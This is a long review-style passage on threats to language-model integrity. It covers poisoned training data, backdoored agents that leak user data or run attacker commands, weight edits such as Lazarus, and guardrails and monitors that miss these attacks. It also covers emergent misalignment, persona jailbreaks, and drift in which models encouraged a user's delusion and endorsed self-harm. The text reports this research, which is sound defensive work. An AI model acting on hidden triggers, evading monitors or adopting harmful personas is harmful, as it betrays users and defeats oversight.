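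The experiments tested agents that handled customer-service requests with a set of tools (the τ-Bench benchmark) and agents that carried out tasks on websites (the WebArena benchmark). The attack succeeded if the agent sent private information about the user or the user's goal to the attacker's server. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, with one attempt per task, averaged over three trials for customer service and two for the web.

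| Attack | Customer-service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning | 97.1% (100 poisoned examples, about 4,000 clean) | 99.1% (454 poisoned, about 45,000 clean) |
| Backdoored model, then clean fine-tuning | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | 100% (200 poisoned of about 4,000) | 91.7% (1,242 poisoned of about 54,000) |

Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold. The customer-service attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, but it worked on 1% of tasks with 80 and on 97% with 100. The web attack needed at least 225 examples to work. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs had suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. These experiments can't test this, because the amount of clean data was fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together.

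Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the customer-service attack succeeded in 47% of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's wording. On web tasks, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text succeeded on 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random identifiers of the same length succeeded on only 8.4%. This is surprising, since a string that appears nowhere else has no clean examples competing with it. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that a model needs more examples to learn a trigger that lacks the patterns of natural language. A human reviewer would also be less likely to notice the trigger that reads like page text.

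The backdoored models in the second attack kept the behaviour through further fine-tuning on clean data. For customer service, this fine-tuning used up to 5,000 examples, though only 70 came from customer-service tasks and the rest showed general tool use. The poisoning rates were very high, at 50% for customer service and 25% for the web, so a lighter backdoor might not last as well. But clean examples that never contain the trigger provide little training signal to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor with 2,000 examples, but they knew the unwanted behaviour and trained directly against it.

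For environment poisoning, the trigger was the injected instruction itself, so Boisvert and colleagues ask whether they had simply measured prompt injection. The student obeyed the same instruction on 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before fine-tuning, and became much more susceptible afterwards. Some of the increase on web tasks may come from greater general competence. The student completed only 0.6% of them before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards, and an agent that can barely operate a browser will also fail to carry out many of an attacker's instructions.

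### How the defences did

The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues therefore ran four guardrail models (classifiers that flag unsafe text) on the training data. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The one that caught the most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of clean customer-service examples, because these contain addresses and card numbers.

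Environment poisoning gives filters more to detect because the injected instruction stays in the trace. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. About 380 would still have got through, which is between the 225 at which direct poisoning of the web agent began to work and the 454 that made it reliable. In customer service, the best guardrail caught 20.8% of the poisoned examples and would have missed 158, more than enough for the attack to work if the threshold for direct poisoning applies.

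A method called Watch the Weights looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It flagged every malicious case, but also 97% of benign customer-service tasks and all benign web tasks, which makes it useless in practice. It had been calibrated on data that differed from the agent's real work, as many developers would have to do.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models also judged each action while the agent was running. On web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every attack with no false alarms, while the full GPT-5 caught only 29%. On customer service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of benign cases. Sending data to an outside service can be part of an agent's job, so a judge can't recognise the attack from the action alone. It also needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.

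All this training was supervised fine-tuning, which developers often follow with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues predicted that reinforcement learning would not remove a backdoor, because a reward for finishing the task does not penalize an agent that also leaks the user's data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the attacks above put the harmful behaviour in the training data, where a good enough filter could have found it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, requires no such content. In an experiment Banerjee recounts, a teacher model prompted to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although it had seen no text about them.

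The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the student starts with weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where the small change Δ produces the trait. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

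step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that includes the learning rate. The component of this step along Δ has the sign of

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher and usually points partly towards it, whatever the inputs were about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the difference between the two models includes far more than Δ, and learning to imitate the numbers need not move the student towards the trait. The calculation covers one small step and a trait stored in the weights, so it explains the direction of the effect and doesn't predict its size.

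This condition narrows the threat considerably. Text from an unrelated chatbot should not transmit hidden traits, however much of it ends up in a training set. Banerjee worries about a company that trains a new model on synthetic data from a compromised version of its own model. Developers who fine-tune a popular open-weight model on data that someone else generated with the same model could also meet the condition. They could not detect the traits by reading the data, so they need to know which model produced it.

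### Code in a model file and behaviour in its numbers

An attacker who distributes a finished model does not need to influence anyone else's training. Users download checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, from public sites such as Hugging Face, and other users have modified many of these checkpoints.

Some file formats allow a checkpoint to carry code that runs when the user loads it. Security researchers have found malicious files like this on public sites, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). The usual remedies are scanners and safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code. These remedies work because a list of weights doesn't need to contain a program.

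A backdoor, by contrast, is stored in the model's weights, so the file loads normally and an ordinary scan finds nothing wrong. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having effectively learned a conditional instruction. Microsoft also cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove this sort of behaviour. Some backdoors leave unusual patterns in the weights, so *Model-as-a-Trojan*'s claim that nothing can distinguish a backdoor from any other capability until the trigger appears is too broad, though it holds for scanners that check the file format.

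Adapters carry the same risk in a smaller file. In the common type known as LoRA, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a matrix of existing weights W:

W′ = W + BA

Users share adapters, merge several into one model and upload the result. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites earlier work in which backdoored adapters spread this way. After a few rounds of merging, someone who downloads the model may not know who made its parts.

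### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker can also change a model without any further training in the usual sense. In 2022, researchers located weights in the middle of a language model that help it recall particular facts, and altered a fact by adding a matrix built from just two vectors, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an internal signal h, the edited weights produce Wh + u(v · h). If v matches the signal for one subject and hardly any others, v · h is close to zero for other subjects, so the model's answers about them barely change. Later work extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Developers can use such edits to correct a model, but the same method can also insert falsehoods.

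In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the security company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to give one false answer, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). Such a model gives a false answer to people who ask about one subject, and the harm depends on whether they believe it.

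Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a comparably small edit can do much more when the model controls tools. Their method, Lazarus, alters fewer than ten neurons (units of the network) that normally contribute almost nothing to the output. When the trigger appears in the context, the agent issues a fixed command that can give the attacker the same access the agent has. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for terminal work, changing seven neurons made the attack succeed in 98.8% of triggered test cases. The attack did not activate in any of the benign cases they tested.

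The paper describes the larger models tested as equally vulnerable, but the attack was less reliable on at least one of them. On Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded 51.0% of the time when the edit was fitted to 23 examples and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400. One edit also carried over to an agent with a different command format, where it produced the exact action 40% of the time.

The core idea came from Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing and testing it, and also used AI agents to build a detector. The detector, which had no access to the original weights, caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That may be good enough for a company vetting one model, but on a public site where one checkpoint in a thousand had such a backdoor, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

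Comparing a suspect file with the original weights works better, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly while Lazarus makes large changes to very few of them. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

Fine-tuning takes more work than editing a few neurons, but it can produce a more selective backdoor. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study with Northeastern University. In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it with a claim of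 better performance, but doesn't control who downloads it or which software they use to run it. The trigger is in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file in a code project.

Syros and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using three harmful actions: deleting the user's work, leaking the user's commands and giving the attacker remote access. On tasks similar to the training data, the attack succeeded in 86–100% of trials when a quarter or half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. On five unfamiliar open-source projects, it succeeded in 33–63% of trials with a quarter of the data poisoned and 84–95% with half. With 10% or less poisoned, the success rate on these projects was zero in tests of one of the three actions.

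This contrast may explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed so little poisoned data for their direct attack. They trained and tested each agent on the same type of task, so their 2.5% figure may apply only to tasks like those in training. Someone who contributes to another developer's dataset could rarely supply a quarter of it, but an attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls all of the fine-tuning data and could use the high shares of poisoned data in *Kerkoporta*.

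The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, and the researchers used a phase of reinforcement learning to restore their performance. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of terminal work, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%. Its attack success rate meanwhile went from 94.8% to 96.2%. This fits Boisvert and colleagues' prediction about reinforcement learning, although the phase lasted only 12 steps and the attacker ran it.

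The repair worked less well for the larger model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after 22 steps. Most of the loss came from runs that exceeded the time limit. A user who compared this checkpoint with the original would have had good reason to reject it, whether or not it contained a backdoor.

Success also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The researchers had prepared the poisoned data with Claude Code, where the backdoor worked in 97% of trials for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in a harness called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The researchers also trained versions whose backdoor activated only in a chosen harness, so safety tests in any other harness would have missed it. The models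 had learned to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch the attack even if the final reply to the user leaves the trigger out.

Altering a model in these ways is cheap. The supervised fine-tuning in *Kerkoporta* ran on a single GPU. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026; roughly, "AI poisoning is frighteningly cheap"), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than 100 dollars. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between their two model sizes, although the TechNews headline describes larger models as more dangerous. An attacker would also have to get someone to download the altered model, which the price does not include.

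### Tampering and theft

Much of the work on securing frontier models concerns theft, but Banerjee argues that tampering needs as much attention. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND, makes a strong case for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee finds no equivalent framework for protecting their integrity.

Protection against theft does not necessarily prevent tampering. Limits on outgoing data can help against a thief, who has to get a very large file out of the company, but a saboteur might only need to add a few hundred examples to a dataset or change a few neurons in a file that never leaves the building. An employee who has no permission to copy the weights may still have permission to edit training data. Banerjee also describes a model swap, in which someone with access to the deployment servers replaces the approved weights with a version trained elsewhere.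 Clean training data would not prevent this, but regularly checking the running file against a fingerprint of the approved one would reveal it.

Banerjee considers direct changes to the weights a lesser danger, because developers save snapshots during training and record how well each one performs, so damage would show up as a sudden drop. These records would reveal crude damage such as random noise. But Lazarus hardly affects ordinary performance, so a developer would have to compare the weights with a saved snapshot to detect it. Banerjee suspects that companies in a hurry may skip such checks.

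In some ways, tampering is less worrying than theft. A backdoor that acts in many situations will probably turn up in testing, and one triggered by an obscure phrase can do little unless the attacker gets that phrase into the model's input. Banerjee raises this objection to their own scenario, in which a sabotaged coding agent fills American software with security flaws. A company can also replace a tampered model with a clean copy, but it cannot recall a stolen one. It must first discover the tampering, however, and by then the model may have written months of flawed code or leaked its users' secrets.

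Banerjee's one example from a released model, xAI's Grok 4, was apparently an accident. The model had trained on so many public posts by a well-known jailbreak writer that a short phrase associated with that person could switch off its refusals. The most serious threat Banerjee describes is a model secretly trained to serve an attacker's interests in every situation, without a trigger. Banerjee judged that models did not yet have the awareness and skill for this, but expected them to acquire both soon.

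### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the result, and the original developer cannot correct the copies. Users can partly protect themselves by downloading from the original publisher or by comparing a modified version with its claimed base model. Once they have a sound copy on their own machines, nobody can change it without access to those machines.

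To change a closed model's file, an attacker would normally need to be an insider with the right permissions or take over an employee's account, the development pipeline or the storage system. Customers cannot inspect the weights or tell whether they have changed, so they depend entirely on the company's own controls. A malicious change would reach every customer, as would a repair. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the altered version reaches only that customer and the people who use the customer's products.

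Many products fall between the two. A company may take an open-weight model, fine-tune it on private data and sell access to the result without publishing the weights. Its customers inherit any backdoor in the original model and may not know which model that was. The company's fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, since the ones that Boisvert and colleagues planted survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

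## The Assistant persona: set by training, moved by conversation

The backdoors described so far mostly link one response to one trigger. Training can also change a model's general character, so that it answers differently even on subjects that were not in the training data. A single conversation can do the same without changing the weights.

A persona is a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, such as agreeing with the user or admitting uncertainty. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines how strongly a model expresses a persona p as an average:

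E_p(θ; c, x) = average of s_p(x, y) over answers y ~ p_θ(y | x, c)

Here x is the situation, c is an instruction that may request a persona, and s_p scores how strongly the answer y shows trait p. An attacker can raise the average score by changing the weights θ or the text in c and x. A trait may score low under the default instructions and high under others, so a model that behaves well as the Assistant may still play a harmful character on request.

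### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, set out a theory of where the Assistant comes from in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. To predict the next line of a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model needs some representation of what each knows and wants. Pretraining on a large part of the web therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

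The theory predicts how a model will generalise from a training example with input x and output y: the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would answer x with y. In its strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious (all figures here are invented). Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in one answer in a thousand, and a malicious one in half of them. After one flawed answer, the odds are 99 × 0.001 to 1 × 0.5, or about 5 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. If the user had asked for flawed code to show a class, both programmers would have supplied it, and the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but it shows why the same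 answer can teach a model different things depending on the request.

Some of the evidence is behavioural. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, the stock example from stories about AI takeovers. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught any of this. But almost any theory would predict that a system trained on human writing would sound human, so this evidence is fairly weak.

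Studies of models' internals provide better evidence. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into thousands of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses most of the existing concepts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) likewise reports that emotions are as easy to read from the activations of base models, which have had only pretraining, as from those of instruction-tuned models. Marks and colleagues caution that reused features may be easier to interpret, in which case today's tools would make reuse look more extensive than it is.

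### How much the persona explains

Researchers disagree about whether anything besides the persona drives a model's behaviour. One view compares the model to a shoggoth, an alien creature from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals that could override the character. The opposite view compares the model to an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses among personas and so serves an aim that none of them has.

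Marks and colleagues illustrate this middle possibility with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Suppose a developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system deceives users even though neither character lies, and an auditor looking for signs of a dishonest persona would find none.

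One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message that offered a task the model usually prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The model continued the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it assigned about equal probability to each across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the model has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters the model simulates, so the result does not settle the dispute.

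For information attacks, the theory is most useful where training changes many behaviours together. It is less useful for a backdoor such as Lazarus, in which changing seven neurons makes an agent issue a fixed command. Marks and colleagues discuss a related case, in which meaningless strings make a model comply with harmful requests, and attribute it to errors in how the model simulates the Assistant. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if any case that doesn't fit can be called an error.

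### Narrow bad examples and broad bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave well outside that task, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming.

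They also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure answers, but to requests for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in their tests. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which depended on what the code implied about its writer.

The effect does not depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information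 than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report comparable rates for four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% (one answer in 240) after training on good answers in the same subjects. The creators of the harmful datasets had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged, so a developer using such filters would have missed the rest. However, every example in these datasets was bad, and few outside contributors to a company's training data could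 arrange that.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment, as if fine-tuning wore away what post-training had added. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

They also found a feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, whose activity increased in every misaligned model they examined. In pretraining text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. To test whether it caused the misalignment, they used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding this feature's direction to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

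Vetter and colleagues confirmed this on the open models. With a single feature, they made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had, while random features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs a language model had written from the same material did.

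An attacker therefore could not rely on villain stories to corrupt a model during fine-tuning, and the form of the examples seems to matter as much as their subject. Hu and colleagues found roughly the reverse for pretraining, where plain prose planted a more durable backdoor than imitated conversations. The results are compatible because the two studies differ in training stage and target behaviour.

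### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Benign training appears to repair the damage with few examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the usual tests after this and other repairs, then asked the same questions with a feature of the bad training data added. They asked models trained on insecure code that nobody had requested to format their answers like code, and they told models trained on insecure code requested for teaching that the answer was for a class and had a legitimate purpose.

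| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with benign chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions about the sea or fish |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

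Mixing in benign data had mostly hidden the misalignment. Training on benign data afterward worked much better, but it left a small amount of misalignment that did not show up in answers to the ordinary questions. The last row also corrects the original study, in which the teaching control had looked harmless. But the result varied by model, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

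These models have in effect learned a backdoor that nobody designed. In the recipe experiment, every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe, so the model learned to behave badly when the conversation was about the sea. An attacker who slips bad examples on one topic into a large, clean dataset may get the same result without choosing a trigger. To find these backdoors, developers need test questions that resemble their own training data, including the parts they have no reason to suspect.

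### Learning from statements about an assistant

A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions alone. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, despite having seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In 2025, Hua and colleagues used documents stating that a certain model adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code only during evaluations. The model began to do this when there were signs that it was being evaluated. Marks and colleagues, who recount both experiments, argue that descriptions of the Assistant, like examples of its behaviour, are evidence about its character.

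Ordinary writing about AI may therefore influence the models trained on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

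Hu and colleagues' poisoned text, written as plain statements, may have worked in a similar way. But Tice and colleagues controlled the whole corpus, so we can't infer from their experiment how much text an outsider would need to publish to change a model's character.

### Inoculation prompting

Since the implied character matters so much, a developer can limit the damage by changing what a bad example implies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train as usual, and remove the instruction when the model goes into use. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an added instruction to speak Spanish learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

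The fine-tuning loss suggests why this works. The less probable an answer is under the model, the larger the loss. If an instruction raises the probability of an unwanted answer from 1% to 50%, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.7 (using natural logarithms), so training should change the weights much less. Tan and colleagues tested whether the instruction has to make the behaviour less surprising to the model, and found that it does. An instruction whose meaning depended on an invented fact had no effect until they had taught the model that fact.

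An instruction describing the assistant as malicious almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task in each. The method also worked against a deliberate backdoor. Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 insecure coding examples that contained a trigger with 6,000 secure examples that did not, and added an instruction to every example describing the assistant as misbehaving only when an unusual token appears. This largely disabled the trigger, although the instruction did not identify it. Because every example received the same instruction, the defender did not need to know which ones were poisoned. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective. A defender therefore needs a fairly accurate guess about the kind of attack, but not its details.

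The weakness of inoculation is that the instruction can itself become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same format as those 90 answers. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most training runs, but the figure was close to 100% when the inoculation instruction was present. In some runs, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the persona back.

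*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to ordinary inoculation attaching the instruction to every example, so the model never trains on good behaviour without it. Their refinement, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of examples known to be clean. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. They paired the clean examples with various ordinary instructions and gave the inoculation instruction to all the others.

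They tried this on six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation when the instructions did not ask for it. The models also kept more of the desired trait on average. Bad examples sorted into the clean set by mistake did considerable harm, while clean examples left among the bad ones did little, so a defender should admit an example to the clean set only when confident about it.

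The researchers also found two ways to weaken the backdoor that inoculation creates. In backdoor dilution, they replaced some of the bad answers that followed the inoculation instruction with good ones. The unwanted behaviour fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so replacing half the answers left about half of it. The other method trains the model to misbehave only when the instruction comes with a secret password, which an operator could delete from users' messages. Both methods make accidental triggering less likely, but the researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might restore the behaviour. Each experiment also involved only one unwanted trait, while real training data may contain several at once.

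### Persona vectors

Instructions and training seem to act on the same internal representations. Chen and colleagues showed this in 2025 with persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation when the model shows a trait) − (mean activation when it does not)

A developer needs only a description of the trait. Software can use it to generate the instructions and questions that produce answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Adding αv, a multiple of the trait's vector v, to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. The developer can also monitor the trait without changing anything, by measuring how far the activations point along v.

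Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the context can all move a model along these vectors. An attack through the weights and an attack through the conversation can therefore have much the same effect inside the model, and one monitor could in principle detect both. Only the effect of the attack through the weights persists after the conversation ends.

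### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this method from single traits to whole characters. They studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, from *gamer* and *consultant* to *oracle* and *hive*. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model discarded answers in which the model did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

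They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between each pair of models. Ghosts, bards and other fanciful characters were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. On a scale with the most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was within 0.03 of the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

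For the rest of their experiments, they defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

v = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean activation across the roles)

Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to stop identifying itself as an AI. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered Qwen named its developer, while the steered model gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

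The axis also has a meaning in base models, which have had no post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers. This fits the persona selection model, because post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters already in the base model.

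### Persona-based jailbreaks

A persona-based jailbreak tells the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairs of a persona instruction and a harmful question, drawn from an existing dataset that covers 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. These rates are per response, so they correspond to a single attempt. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

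The persona instruction was in the system prompt, which an operator normally writes, so the figures may overstate what a user could do with an ordinary message. But one of the case studies put the jailbreak in the user's first message, and it still worked.

Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still answered, but turned the question towards something harmless. Steering the other way made the jailbreaks slightly more successful. The axis therefore affects the behaviour as well as correlating with it.

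Role-play does not remove the Assistant completely. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings in a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B: the default Assistant, four assigned personas and characters in stories. The assigned personas shared many features with the Assistant and added others for style and subject. In the middle and later layers of the network, features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour were still partly active during role-play but absent from stories. Strengthening some early-layer features could bring the Assistant back after a persona had begun to speak. Only a handful of features met the study's criteria, so the exact proportions mean little, but the result suggests that some of the Assistant remains for a defence to restore even after a jailbreak has worked.

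### Drift in ordinary conversation

A model can leave the Assistant persona without any attack. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in four kinds of conversation. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The three models being tested stayed within the Assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing. All three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

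Requests for a defined task, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model closest to the Assistant end. It moved furthest away when users disclosed painful feelings, demanded descriptions of inner experience, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or asked for writing in a particular voice.

To test whether this distance matters, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with Qwen by assigning a role and asking a harmless question, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model went on to give harmful answers. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since *angel* and *demon* are about equally far from the Assistant but *demon* led to more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end very rarely led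 to harmful ones, so distance is better for identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones.

In longer conversations, models that drifted sometimes gave alarming replies. Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

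### How long drift lasts

Lu and colleagues also asked what determines a model's position on the axis at each turn. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and tested how well these predicted the position of the model's next answer. The latest message predicted that position well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous answer poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

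The results fit better with the latest message largely setting the model's position than with each emotional message pushing the model a little further from where it already was. The message should have predicted the change in position if the effect were cumulative. If the latest message does largely set the position, drift lasts only as long as the user keeps sending the kind of message that causes it, and an ordinary request should bring the Assistant back.

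In one case study, a user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to play a broker of illegal financial information, and its position dropped. The user then asked for several practical explanations, and the model returned to the Assistant's range. It had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated trials. The return gave only partial protection, since the jailbreak was still in the context and the model gave a harmful answer in the other half of the trials.

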